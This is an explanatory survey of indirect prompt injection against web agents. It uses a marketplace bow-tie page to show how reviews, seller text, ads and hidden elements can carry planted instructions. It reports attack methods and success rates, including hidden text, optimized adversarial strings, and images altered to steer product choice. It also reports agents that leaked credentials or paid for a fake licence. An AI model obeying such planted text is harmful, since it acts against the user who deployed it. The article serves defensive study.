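# Mixed-provenance web pages and the limits of isolating what a model reads

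## Who supplies the content of a single web page?

Several parties usually supply the content of a web page, even though it looks like a single document. On a shopping site, the company's developers supply the menus and buttons, sellers supply the product descriptions, customers supply the reviews, and advertisers supply the banners. People use layout and habit to tell these sources apart, and few shoppers would follow an instruction in a product review. Language models now read such pages and act on them on people's behalf. A model receives the text from all these parties together, so anyone who can add a sentence to the page can try to use it to steer the model.

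### Web agents and planted instructions

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task, such as booking a flight or ordering a shirt. Software around the model captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs an action, and the software performs it in the browser and captures the page again. This loop can repeat many times in a single task. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) allowed their agents up to 120 steps per task. At each step, the model receives whatever the page shows at that point.

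An agent acts on a web page through a few simple commands. In the experiments in *Prismata*, a paper on defending web agents (Villa and Tan, 2026), the agent could click, fill in or clear a field, choose from a list, hover, press keys, or drag one element onto another. It could also switch tabs, go back, wait, send the user an answer, or report that the task was impossible. Every command that touches the page specifies its target by an identifier, as in "click element 101". An observer can't tell from the command alone what it will do, because the same click might complete a purchase, post a reply to a reviewer or open an advertisement. That information is only on the page, so an agent of this kind has to read the page before it can do anything useful there.

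At each step, the model works only from its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can process at once. The window contains the user's request, the standing instructions from the agent's developer, the record of earlier steps and the page. The model processes all of this as one long sequence. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends and train the model to treat everything between the marks as information rather than instructions, but nothing in the sequence forces the model to obey one part and only read another.

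When a browser loads a page's code, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree in which every heading, button, picture and paragraph is an element inside a larger element, up to a single root. For example, the text of a review sits inside a review card, which sits inside a list of reviews, which sits inside the main column of the page. Developers give many of these containers names such as "review-card", mostly for styling. Agents typically work from a reduced text version of this tree, a screenshot, or both.

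In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions on an open web page even when the user could not see them. *WIPI* (2024) tested the attack on complete web agents and reported an average success rate above 90% across ChatGPT plugins, browsing assistants and open-source agents.

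### One product page, part by part

For example, a small business might sell a silk bow tie through a marketplace that runs the site and handles the payment, and a user might tell her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie it can find. Villa and Tan use nearly the same errand in their own example. Their shopper is Alice, and an attacker, Eve, has left a review on the product page containing an instruction to reply to it with the user's credit card details. Eve used the review form as any customer would, without breaking into anything, and the site published what she wrote.

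The bow-tie page has at least eight kinds of parts. The table below describes a common arrangement, but marketplaces differ, most of all in how closely they check what other people submit.

| Part of the page | Who wrote it | Which server delivers it | Does the site's owner check it? | Which tasks need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and buy button | The marketplace's developers | The marketplace's | Yes, it is the owner's own work | Nearly all: searching, ordering, returning goods |
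| Seller's title and description | The seller | The marketplace's | Against listing rules, seldom sentence by sentence | Finding the right item; questions about size or fabric |
| Product photo | The seller or the manufacturer | The marketplace's image server, often under another domain name | Against image rules | Matching a colour or pattern |
| Reviews and reviewer names | Customers, or anyone with an account | The marketplace's | Through moderation, sometimes only after a complaint | "Order the best-reviewed one"; questions about fit and wear |
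| Sponsored placement | An advertiser, who may be another seller | The marketplace's advertising system or an outside advertising company | Against advertising rules, rarely each advertisement as it appears | Hardly any |
| Recommendations | The site's software picks the items; other sellers wrote the titles | The marketplace's | The owner controls the choice, not the wording | Comparing alternatives |
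| Embedded video | The seller, or someone with an account on a video platform | The video platform's | The owner picks the player, not always the title or captions | Seeing how the tie looks when worn |
| Hidden elements (picture descriptions, collapsed tabs, off-screen text) | Any of the parties above | The same server as the surrounding part | Only if the check covers the code as well as the visible text | Identifying buttons and pictures without seeing them |

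Authorship and delivery come apart almost at once. The marketplace's own server sends out the menu, the seller's description, the reviews and the recommendations, and of these the marketplace wrote only the menu. The product photo may arrive from a domain with an unfamiliar name although the marketplace runs that server too. Someone who sorted the page by delivering server would put Eve's review next to the buy button and the photo among the foreign material. (Browsers do sort by server, through the unit they call an origin, and they do it for good reasons that have little to do with authorship.)

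The recommendation strip under the bow tie shows a dozen other products, each with a title its seller wrote. One seller's title can therefore appear on the pages of hundreds of competing products, whose sellers had no say in it. An agent may read an attacker's words this way without ever opening the attacker's listing.

Hidden elements are awkward because a supplier can fill them without changing what the screen shows. Many have legitimate uses, such as describing a picture for blind users or holding washing instructions in a tab until someone opens it. Villa and Tan give the example of a user-profile section whose picture description contains a display name that a user typed into a form. A moderator looking at the finished page sees a portrait, while an agent working from the text version gets the name and anything else the user wrote in that field.

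How much of this content an agent could do without depends on the last column of the table. Cancelling a subscription, an example from Villa and Tan, should require nothing that users, sellers or advertisers wrote. Nikolić and colleagues built ten mock websites, among them a web shop, a bank, a forum and a job board. For each site, they wrote five tasks that an agent can complete using only the site's own material and five that depend on material from others. "Filter to show only size S products" belongs to the first group because the site supplies both the filter and the count. Sending money to a grocer belongs to the second when the account number has to come from past transactions. So does finding out how many votes a forum post has. The site counts the votes, but the agent presumably must first recognise the post by a title that a user chose. Nikolić and colleagues chose the even split,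 so it does not show how often real users ask for each kind of task.

On the bow-tie page, a small change in the wording of a task can determine whether the agent has to read the reviews. "Order this tie in navy" requires the colour list and the buy button. "Order the best-reviewed tie" might require only the average star rating, which the marketplace computes itself, if the user is content with the highest average. If she wants a tie that reviewers say stays in place through a long evening, the agent has to look for that in the reviews.

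### Why sites are built this way

An online marketplace earns money by charging sellers for a place to list their products. It can offer millions of products without buying or describing any of them, because each seller stocks the goods, photographs them and writes the text. The seller knows details that the marketplace doesn't, such as a tie's fabric and length. To write every description itself, the marketplace would have to operate like an ordinary shop and hire people to examine every item.

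Reviews are useful to buyers because customers write them, not the marketplace or the seller. Moderators can remove abuse and obvious fraud, but a site that rewrote its reviews into safe, uniform sentences would take away what people come to read. The software that recommends related products copies each title from its listing, since no one could write new text for every combination of product and visitor.

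A site's owner is furthest removed from the advertisements on its pages. The site reserves a space, and while the page loads, an exchange auctions that space to advertisers' software within a fraction of a second and the winner's advertisement appears. Two visitors to the same page can see different advertisements, and the owner does not know when publishing the page what either will see. Advertisers also choose who sees their advertisements. Villa and Tan therefore assume an attacker who may work out the agent's task from web tracking and tailor the planted text to it, so that an agent shopping for a bow tie reads an instruction about bow ties.

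At least 90% of web pages load something from one or more third parties (outside suppliers), according to the *Third Parties* chapter of HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), an annual survey whose latest edition covers 16.2 million websites. On desktop, the median page sends 83 requests to third parties, and the median among the 1,000 most visited sites is 129. On mobile, the figures are 79 and 106. All four medians rose during the year, by about five requests across the whole web and by 15 among the top 1,000. The leading categories of third party are advertising, analytics and content delivery networks, which store copies of files close to visitors.

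A third-party script that the owner chose may load a second script from another company, which loads an image from yet another. The chapter reports that the median length of such chains is three, and the longest in the data had 2,285 links. An owner who has a contract with the company at the start of a chain may never have heard of the one at the end. The chapter also reports that most of the domains receiving the most consent signals (records of whether a visitor has agreed to tracking) belong to advertising companies, which run exchanges, bidding platforms and ad servers.

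These numbers probably undercount the outside companies. The number of different third-party domains per page fell in 2025 while the number of requests rose. The chapter suggests that part of the fall occurred because sites can run outside services under their own domain names, or send data to them from server to server, which browser-based measurements don't detect. The crawler also doesn't scroll, so it can miss parts of a page that load only when a visitor scrolls down.

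A larger difficulty for the bow-tie page is that the survey counts servers. It defines a third party as a source on a different site from the one the visitor opened, so anything served from the site's own domain counts as first-party, whoever wrote it. The seller's description, the reviews and the recommendations would add nothing to the third-party total if the marketplace serves them itself. A typeface loaded from Google would add to it, even though it contains no sentences for a model to read. The figures are good evidence that owners assemble their pages from many sources and do not oversee all of them, but they give little indication of how much text on a page comes from people the owner cannot vouch for.

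Villa and Tan's own count comes closer to that. They took 2,832 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, each from a different heavily visited domain, and another 2,832 from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on interactive websites. A language model went through the DOM of each page and flagged every element that came from a user, a hosted business or an external service. It flagged 24,992 elements in the archive pages, or about nine per page, and 65,416 in the task recordings, or about 23 per page, for a total of 90,408. The higher figure is more relevant to agents because it comes from pages people were using to complete tasks. Both figures are estimates because a model did the labelling, although the researchers tuned its instructions against pages they had checked by hand. The model also counted elements, so a single review with a name, a date and a paragraph of text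 may appear several times.

### Four classes of supplier

The labels in that count come from a scheme with four classes. Developer content is what the site's staff wrote, such as the account settings. User content comes from members of the public who use the site, such as posts, comments and reviews. Hosted-party content comes from businesses that publish through someone else's site, typically marketplace sellers. External content comes from outside services whose material the site embeds, such as advertisements and social media posts.

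Most parts of the bow-tie page are easy to classify. The menu and the buy button are developer content. The title, description and photo are hosted-party content, the reviews and reviewer names are user content, and the embedded video is external content. Recommendations need two labels, because the developers wrote the heading and the frame around each item, while other sellers wrote the titles inside. A sponsored placement is harder to classify if the advertiser is another seller on the same marketplace, because it is hosted-party content by author but an advertisement by function.

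Distinguishing sellers from reviewers and advertisers is useful because tasks need different combinations of their text. An agent that compares fabrics needs the sellers' descriptions but not the reviews or advertisements. If everything the developers did not write had one label, a defence could not let in the descriptions without also letting in the advertisements.

When Villa and Tan's model labelled the 5,664 pages, it flagged user, hosted-party and external content and treated everything else as developer content. This default is a weakness, because any advertisement the model failed to recognise ended up in the most trusted class. Treating every unrecognised element as foreign would be more cautious, but it would soon hide the menus and buttons that the agent needs.

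The text alone cannot show which class it belongs to. *Prismata* opens with a shopping example that counts product listings as content from the site's developers, but its later description of what an attacker may control counts marketplace seller listings as content from hosted parties. These are consistent if the first shop sells its own stock and the second lets others sell. But a page for a bow tie could look and read the same in both shops, and the difference would be in a contract that no visitor sees.

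### Provenance and trust

Provenance is who wrote or supplied something, and trust, in the sense that matters for an agent, is whether the site's owner can vouch for it. Nikolić and colleagues classify content as untrusted if the owner cannot vouch for it, regardless of who supplied it. They count a shop's official product listings and descriptions as trusted, but not the hotel names, descriptions and photos that property owners supply to the travel site Booking.com. Although a hotel description serves the same purpose as a product description, they treat it more strictly because an unknown number of strangers can write one.

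The definition also covers material that the owner fetched on purpose. Suppose the marketplace adds delivery estimates or extra listings from a partner company's database to its pages. The text arrives from the marketplace's own server and in its own layout, and no customer or seller typed it in. Nikolić and colleagues still treat it as untrusted if the owner cannot vouch for what the partner sends.

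Conversely, a site may trust external content. Many sites use a specialised company to handle payments, and the payment form on the checkout page may come directly from that company's server. The form would be external in the four-class scheme, like a banner. Yet the marketplace selected the company, has a contract with it and entrusts it with customers' card numbers, so it has every reason to vouch for the form. An agent that discarded all external content would lose the payment form and be unable to pay for the tie.

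Two suppliers of the same class can also deserve different treatment. For example, a large manufacturer and a seller who opened an account yesterday are both hosted parties on a marketplace. The marketplace may have agreed the text on the manufacturer's official store page line by line, while no one there has read what the new seller submitted. It could vouch for the manufacturer's description of its bow tie, but it would be rash to vouch for the new seller's. The four classes are a useful first guess at trust when nothing else is known about a page, but an owner who knows its suppliers can judge them more accurately.

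All of this depends on the page's owner being honest, which both papers assume. An honest owner may host an attacker's words but does not write any. Nikolić and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong incentives to keep their own content clean. This argument is reasonable for large marketplaces but weaker when an agent follows search results to a little-known shop. For unknown pages, Nikolić and colleagues suggest falling back on defences that carry no guarantee.

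Even on an honest site, "trusted" content can be inaccurate. The marketplace itself calculates the bow tie's average of 4.6 stars, and Nikolić and colleagues treat scores and counts of this kind as trusted. But the ratings come from customers, and a seller with enough false accounts could raise the average. An agent can still read the score without risk of being redirected, because a number between one and five can't contain an instruction.

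## What does the model receive when it reads a page?

Web agents receive pages in different forms. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) groups agents by whether they use screenshots, the DOM, or the accessibility tree, a reduced version of the DOM that browsers make for screen readers. The form affects whose words reach the model and whether they come with any sign of who wrote them.

HTML, the code from which a browser builds a page, doesn't require a site to mark who supplied each part, but it often contains hints. Villa and Tan list container names such as "review-card", headings ("Reviews") and labels written for screen readers ("Customer Reviews"). Every conversion keeps some of these hints and drops others.

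### One review in four forms

Suppose a customer called Dana K. gave the bow tie five stars, wrote one sentence and attached a photo with a short description. In simplified HTML, her review might look like this:

```
<section aria-label="Customer reviews">
  <div class="review-card">
    <span>Dana K.</span>
    <span role="img" aria-label="5 out of 5 stars"></span>
    <p>Stayed in place all evening.</p>
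    <img src="/uploads/4821.jpg" alt="Tie at a wedding">
    <button>Helpful</button>
  </div>
</section>
```

An agent that receives raw HTML gets every hint the developers left, including the container name, along with the rest of the code, much of which visitors never see. Raw pages are long. In *Region4Web* (2026), Kwon and Lee counted an average of 2,473 DOM elements per page in Mind2Web, the collection of recorded tasks that Villa and Tan also sampled. In *Beyond Pixels* (2025), 42% of the raw pages exceeded 128,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the limit of GPT-4o, an older model.

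Many newer models accept longer inputs, and the stronger ones seem to benefit from the extra detail. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. Developers of capable agents therefore have a reason to pass on more of the HTML, but doing so also passes on any text hidden in it.

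Extracted text is what remains after a program deletes the markup:

```
Dana K.
Stayed in place all evening.
Helpful
```

The rating and the photo description are missing because the HTML stores them inside tags rather than as text between tags. The containers are gone too, so on the full page the seller's description would run straight into the reviews, and the reviews into the recommendations, with only an occasional heading in between.

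This loss seems to make planted instructions more effective. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected instructions that people had planted on the open web. They gave 13 models 100 pages, each with a different instruction, and asked for a summary of each page in each of four input forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, 1.1% on both HTML and a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the server's raw response, which includes technical headers. The researchers attribute the difference to markup, which shows when an instruction is in a comment or a hidden block, whereas in extracted text the same words look like any other sentence.

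Input length explains part of the difference. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models, compared with 0.7% of the extracted-text runs. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so a gap remains. But the models in this test only wrote summaries, and an agent that can take actions might behave differently.

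The accessibility tree is a compromise between the full code and bare text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes entries that give each element's role, label, description and focus state. Dana's review might become:

```
[204] region 'Customer reviews'
  [206] StaticText 'Dana K.'
  [207] image '5 out of 5 stars'
  [209] StaticText 'Stayed in place all evening.'
  [210] image 'Tie at a wedding'
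  [211] button 'Helpful'
```

The rating and the photo description reappear because both are labels for people who can't see the page. The container's name is missing, and in this example so is the container, so the lines of a second review would continue the same list. Kwon and Lee show the same difficulty with a grid of products and a row of travel reviews, where the cards repeat in sequence and the model has to infer which lines belong together. The label "Customer reviews" is now the only sign that members of the public wrote the lines beneath it, and it exists only because a developer chose to add it. Villa and Tan's software doesn't rely on the tree alone. It uses the full DOM to work out who supplied each part, then gives the agent a filtered tree.

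The accessibility tree is much shorter than the page's code. In Kwon and Lee's tests on WebArena, a set of mock websites, the page took up about 6,100 tokens per step for an agent running on GPT-5.1. But the tree still contains text that an attacker can write. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that read pages through the tree. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with BrowserGym, a research toolkit that connects models to a browser. They titled the paper *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* and presented it at the EMNLP conference as *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

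Johnson and colleagues used a program to generate their planted text. It started from an arbitrary string and replaced tokens step by step, keeping changes that made the model more likely to output a chosen command. The program tested changes against 25 user requests at once, so that the finished string would work whatever the user had asked for. The researchers then tried one string on each of five real sites, with 200 new requests per site. The lowest success rate was 83%, for a string that made the agent click a banner advertisement on a tour company's page. In another test, they prepared a single string on eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. It extracted both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of the two on six.

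The search needs access to the model's parameters, which companies don't publish for closed models. The strings also failed on two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Even on the original model, they worked less reliably when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. The experiment shows that the conversion to an accessibility tree doesn't filter out hostile text, but gives little idea of how often such an attack would succeed against a current commercial agent.

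In a screenshot, Dana's review is a name, five drawn stars, a sentence, a small photo and a button, all in one grid of pixels. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes agents that receive only the screenshot, without page text or a list of elements. The model gets the layout that helps people tell an advertisement from a menu, but not container names, screen-reader labels or link addresses. Only visual cues, such as a heading above the reviews or a small grey "Sponsored", separate one supplier's content from another's, and anyone who controls a picture on the page can imitate those cues.

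Many agents receive a page in more than one form. Some of their software draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, and some sends the screenshot with a text list of clickable elements. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a system that supplies the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot, along with each element's position in the image. Software can use those positions to match parts of the screenshot to elements, so it could carry a label from the DOM over to the screenshot. Villa and Tan mention this possibility for their own defence but did not build it.

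A model given a page in several forms also receives whatever any one of those forms contains. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) gave models the full HTML alongside the visible text, and in that design the visible text offers no protection from what the HTML contains. Adding a screenshot did not help much either in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). On a calendar site, attacks on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded in 8.7% of 104 attempts with the accessibility tree alone and in 10.5% of 105 with a screenshot added. The difference is not statistically significant, although a modest effect would not be detected in samples of this size.

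### Hidden content

The four forms differ in which kinds of hidden text they pass on. The table gives the usual behaviour, but individual tools vary.

| Type of hidden content | Ordinary use | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element switched off by styling | Collapsed menus, closed tabs | Yes | Yes, if the extractor ignores styling | No | No |
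| Text placed off-screen, or in the background's colour | Notes for screen-reader users; otherwise rare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comment in the code | Developers' notes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Picture description | Describing images to blind users | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Accessibility label | Naming buttons that show only an icon | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Structured metadata | Prices and ratings for search engines | Yes | Usually not | No | No |

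People already plant instructions in all of these places. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About half were in response headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and a browser never displays, so most agents would not receive them. Another 1,996 were in structured data and 675 in comments. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden by styling and only 236 were visible; most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers checked. The most common way to hide text was to make it nearly the same colour as its background, followed by placing it underneath another element and placing it outside the visible part of the window. Many pages combined several of these methods.

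These counts are weak evidence about reviewers and sellers. In the part of the collection that came from a general web crawl, site operators had written 80.6% of the instructions, often to disrupt automated visitors or forbid them from reusing the content. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.8%. An attacker who controls only one part of an honest site has fewer places to hide instructions. Eve cannot set response headers, and a review form that accepts only plain text does not let her control the colour or position of her text. She can still type into any field that the site copies into a picture description or an accessibility label. A seller who may format a listing, or an advertiser who delivers a finished banner, has more freedom.

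Criminals also use these places on their own sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that hid instructions in off-screen text or structured metadata. One site was disguised as software documentation and instructed agents to pay for a worthless licence key. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment.

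A small test by one person shows that whether hidden text reaches a model depends on how the text is hidden and the form in which the model receives the page. In September 2026, Saxton (*Hidden prompts in web content*, 2026) published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it. He put them in a code comment, a block switched off by styling, white text on a white background, a picture description, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants. Text extraction removed the comment and the picture description. The other four, three hidden and one visible, reached the model as ordinary page text. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the model answered correctly, reported the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. The test covered one page and one home-built system, so it is weak evidence of how other models would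 respond. But what the extractor kept follows from how extractors work, and anyone can repeat that part of the test.

### Showing the model only what a person can see

An obvious remedy for hidden text is to withhold it from the model. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser component that looks for mismatches between the page's source and what the user sees, and blocks the hidden material before anything reaches the agent's main model. There are many ways to hide text, so *PhantomLint* (2025), which covers PDF files as well as web pages, argues that a detector should not depend on any particular one. Some agents already apply a rougher filter. The text version of the test environment in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) keeps only the visible, clickable part of the accessibility tree. *WebArena* (2023) has an option to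 limit whichever form of the page the agent receives to what fits in the window.

A filter like this would remove a kind of planted text that people actually use. Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of the instructions in their collection as invisible to visitors. The filter would not remove Eve's review, because the marketplace displays reviews for shoppers to read. Nor would it remove advertisements, sellers' descriptions or the visible note on Saxton's page. Visible text is also the easiest route for an attacker who can publish only through a site's normal channels.

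The filter would also withhold useful content, such as the washing instructions in a closed tab or a returns link in a collapsed menu. An agent can open either with an extra step, if it can tell from the visible button that the content is there. Labels for screen readers are harder to do without. A search button may show only a magnifying glass, so that its name appears only in its accessibility label. In Dana's review, the page draws five stars but gives the number only in a label, so an agent limited to visible text would lose her rating, although an agent with a screenshot could count the stars.

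There is also no clear boundary between visible and hidden text. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio with the background was below 4.5 or if it lay outside the visible part of the window. Those rules are sensible for studying text already identified as a planted instruction. Applied as a filter to every page, they would also remove pale grey small print and all the reviews further down, at least until the agent scrolled. Looser rules would let an attacker use text faint enough for a person to miss but clear enough for a model to read.

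### Instructions and manipulation inside images

An image can carry an attack even when the page's text is harmless. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against screenshot-based agents, distinguishes instructions written into the rendered page from small changes to its pixels. Instructions written inside a product photo work on any model that can read text in images, and adding them takes no technical skill. People can read them too, so a moderator who looks at the photo may notice them. But shop photos often contain words, as in a size chart, and banning all such photos would annoy sellers.

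Changes to pixels are less conspicuous. The attacker calculates a faint pattern that alters a model's output while the picture still looks nearly normal to a person. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built 200 test cases on mock websites. Each one combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, a trigger image or text, a starting point and a script that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. In the image attacks, the pattern changes how the model, or a separate captioning program, interprets a single picture.

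In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) altered pixels across the whole page and reported success rates between 97.6% and 99.3% against Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, depending on the action they wanted the model to take. An attacker would need to know the model's internal parameters and control the entire rendered page, which no reviewer or seller does. The page's pixel values also change when it is displayed and captured as a screenshot, and the changes vary by monitor. *MIRAGE* (2026), which proposes a less conspicuous attack, adds that users can easily notice noise spread over a full screen. *MIRAGE*'s own changes can become noticeable on plain, light backgrounds.

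*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic version of the attack for the bow-tie page. The attacker wants the agent to choose a product over its competitors, but controls only one picture, such as the product's thumbnail, and cannot add text or change the page's code. The researchers prepared the picture by placing it in different positions and beside different rival products, because a seller can't know what will appear next to a listing. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen another item when the picture was normal. Across 2,250 such tasks, the agent picked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. In the runs that continued to the end on public websites, it usually also completed the purchase or booking.

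Han and colleagues also retested the attack by Wu and colleagues, adapted to the same goal. They counted it as successful only when the browser carried out the attacker's click, which happened in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases, depending on the agent. Earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often a changed interpretation leads to a changed action, although the attack may have worked less well because it was designed for another purpose.

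The 91.9% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers had full access to the models, which were older open ones such as LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3-Vision. When they reused a picture on a model from a different family, success fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. They also swapped the pictures in locally, inside their own browser, so no real site had to process them. Recompressing every product image, as many sites do, reduced success only to 75.2%. Heavy random noise reduced it to 45.7%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%.

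Software that inspects text has no text to inspect in these cases. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* could test text-based detectors only on agents that received a list of page elements as well as a screenshot. Replacing the picture with a placeholder, as Nikolić and colleagues do with untrusted elements generally, would stop an attack through that picture, but the agent could no longer use it to help a shopper match a colour.

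### Pages that change between reading and acting

The model's copy of a page, whatever its form, records a single moment. The page keeps running while the model chooses an action, which may take several seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent is about to click. The agent's click then opens the advertisement, whereas a person would usually see it appear and wait.

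Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. Some of the changes moved or covered elements. Others changed a value. In one, a ticket price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it, and the user had set a limit of $600. The rest involved something that expired, such as a one-time password. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and most failed on all three. The study assumes an attacker who controls the site and times the changes, but the Forbes case shows that ordinary advertising can have the same effect on an honest site.

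How an agent acts matters here as much as what it reads. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates will click whatever has moved into that position, while one that names an element often avoids this problem because the action follows the element, or fails if the element is gone. Villa and Tan's defence works with named elements, so content that arrives after the capture has no identifier and the agent can't target it until the next step. Naming the element doesn't help in the ticket example, though, because the buy button stays the same while the price beside it changes.

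Jiang and colleagues propose checking the page immediately before each action. The browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is deciding, and the software cancels the action and alerts the user if it finds any. This shortens the unprotected interval from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The check ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but it doesn't test whether a change matters to the task. Rotating advertisements could therefore make it stop the agent repeatedly, even if the bow tie, its price and the buy button all stayed the same.

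## Why do browser security boundaries not separate these parts for a model?

Web browsers handled mixed pages long before web agents existed. A shopper can stay logged in to a marketplace while its pages show reviews from strangers and banners from advertising companies. Browsers make this reasonably safe mainly by controlling which code may run and what data it may read. These controls still work when an agent uses the browser, but they don't cover the words that the agent's software copies from the page into the model's context.

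### How browsers contain planted code

Several of the controls exist because of cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone plants code on a legitimate site and it runs in other visitors' browsers. Suppose Eve types a program into the marketplace's review form, and the site copies it into the product page unchanged. The next shopper's browser receives the program as part of the page and runs it with the same permissions as the marketplace's own code. The program could read the shopper's address, place an order in her name or send her data to Eve.

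The most basic boundary in a browser is the same-origin policy. The browser gives every document an origin, which consists of the scheme (such as https), host name and port number in its address. When a script in one document tries to read another document, the browser blocks it unless all three parts of their origins match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a page counts as foreign because it uses https instead of http, leaves "www" out of the host name, or uses port 8080 instead of the usual 80.

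This rule stops a malicious site in one tab from reading the user's bank account in another. It doesn't stop Eve's program, which arrives inside the marketplace's document and so has the marketplace's origin. A script that the owner deliberately loads from an analytics company also runs with the origin of the page that includes it, not that of the company's server.

Sites therefore sanitise what people submit. HTML uses a few special characters, mainly angle brackets, to mark where code begins and ends. The site replaces these characters in every review with codes that browsers display as ordinary characters, so the shopper's browser shows Eve's program as text instead of running it.

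Sanitisers sometimes miss a case, and a Content Security Policy limits the damage when they do. The site sends this policy with the page, listing the sources scripts may come from. A strict policy excludes scripts written directly into the page, so the browser refuses to run one that slipped through the review form.

Advertisements need different treatment because many contain code that has to run. The site's owner can put an advertisement in a frame, an area of the page where the browser loads a separate document. If that document comes from the advertising company's server, it has the company's origin, and its scripts can't read the page around it. The owner can also sandbox the frame, which blocks actions such as submitting forms or opening windows unless the owner allows them.

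### Why these controls miss planted instructions

All of these methods depend on a browser being able to tell mechanically which parts of a page are code to run and which are content to display. A model's input has no such division, so any sentence in it may affect what the model does next.

Eve's original review, which asks the agent to reply with the user's card details, gets past all these defences. The sanitiser leaves it unchanged because it contains no special characters, and the Content Security Policy has no script to block. If Eve had bought an advertisement instead, putting it in a frame might not help either, because the agent's software may read the frame and add its words to the same context as the rest of the page. Villa and Tan conclude that the defences against cross-site scripting do not carry over to agents.

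A site that sanitised reviews by deleting every sentence that gives an order would lose a lot of ordinary advice, such as "wash by hand" or "buy one size up". No character marks the harmful orders, so a filter has to judge what a sentence means and what it might make an agent do.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) traces the problem to the usual design of the agent loop. The model reads the page and chooses its next action in a single step, so an attacker's text is in its input when it decides. The agent also acts with the user's authority, because it works in a browser where she is logged in. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers by someone who lacks them. If the agent posts the card details, the marketplace receives an ordinary request from a customer's account that violates no browser rule.

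### The origin test on the bow-tie page

The table groups the parts of the bow-tie page by origin, based on a typical arrangement in which the marketplace sells some advertising space itself and gives some to an outside company.

| Part of the page | How it reaches the page | Its origin | Can the owner vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu and buy button | In the page's own document | The marketplace's | Yes |
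| Seller's title and description | In the page's own document | The marketplace's | Usually not |
| Reviews | In the page's own document | The marketplace's | No |
| Recommended products | In the page's own document | The marketplace's | Not for the titles |
| Placement sold by the marketplace | In the page's own document | The marketplace's | Usually not |
| Banner from an outside company | In a frame | The advertising company's | No |
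| Embedded video | In a frame | The video platform's | Usually not |
| Payment form at checkout | In a frame | The payment company's | Yes |

Six of the eight parts contain material that the owner can't fully vouch for, and four of those six have the marketplace's origin. Trusting everything with this origin would let Eve's review through, and rejecting everything from other origins would remove the payment form along with the banner and the video. The product photo doesn't fit the test well, because a picture is part of the page that displays it, not a separate document, even if it comes from another server.

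An owner could change this by serving reviews from a separate host name and displaying them in a frame, much as some sites already do with user-uploaded files. The origins would then match the authors more closely. But every site would have to do this work, and an agent looking for the best-reviewed tie might still have to read the frame's contents.

### Cross-site prompting

Villa and Tan use the term cross-site prompting for indirect prompt injection that an attacker places on an honest site to hijack a visitor's agent. They chose the name because the attack resembles cross-site scripting. In both, the site publishes the attacker's material through a normal feature, and the attack then uses other normal features to do harm. A hijacked agent might send data out in a direct message, post it in a review or change permissions in the account settings.

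Their definition of cross-site prompting assumes that the site already sanitises input, sandboxes advertisements and has a Content Security Policy, and that any script the attacker supplies stays inside a sandboxed frame. The attack therefore remains possible on a site that has every recommended defence against cross-site scripting.

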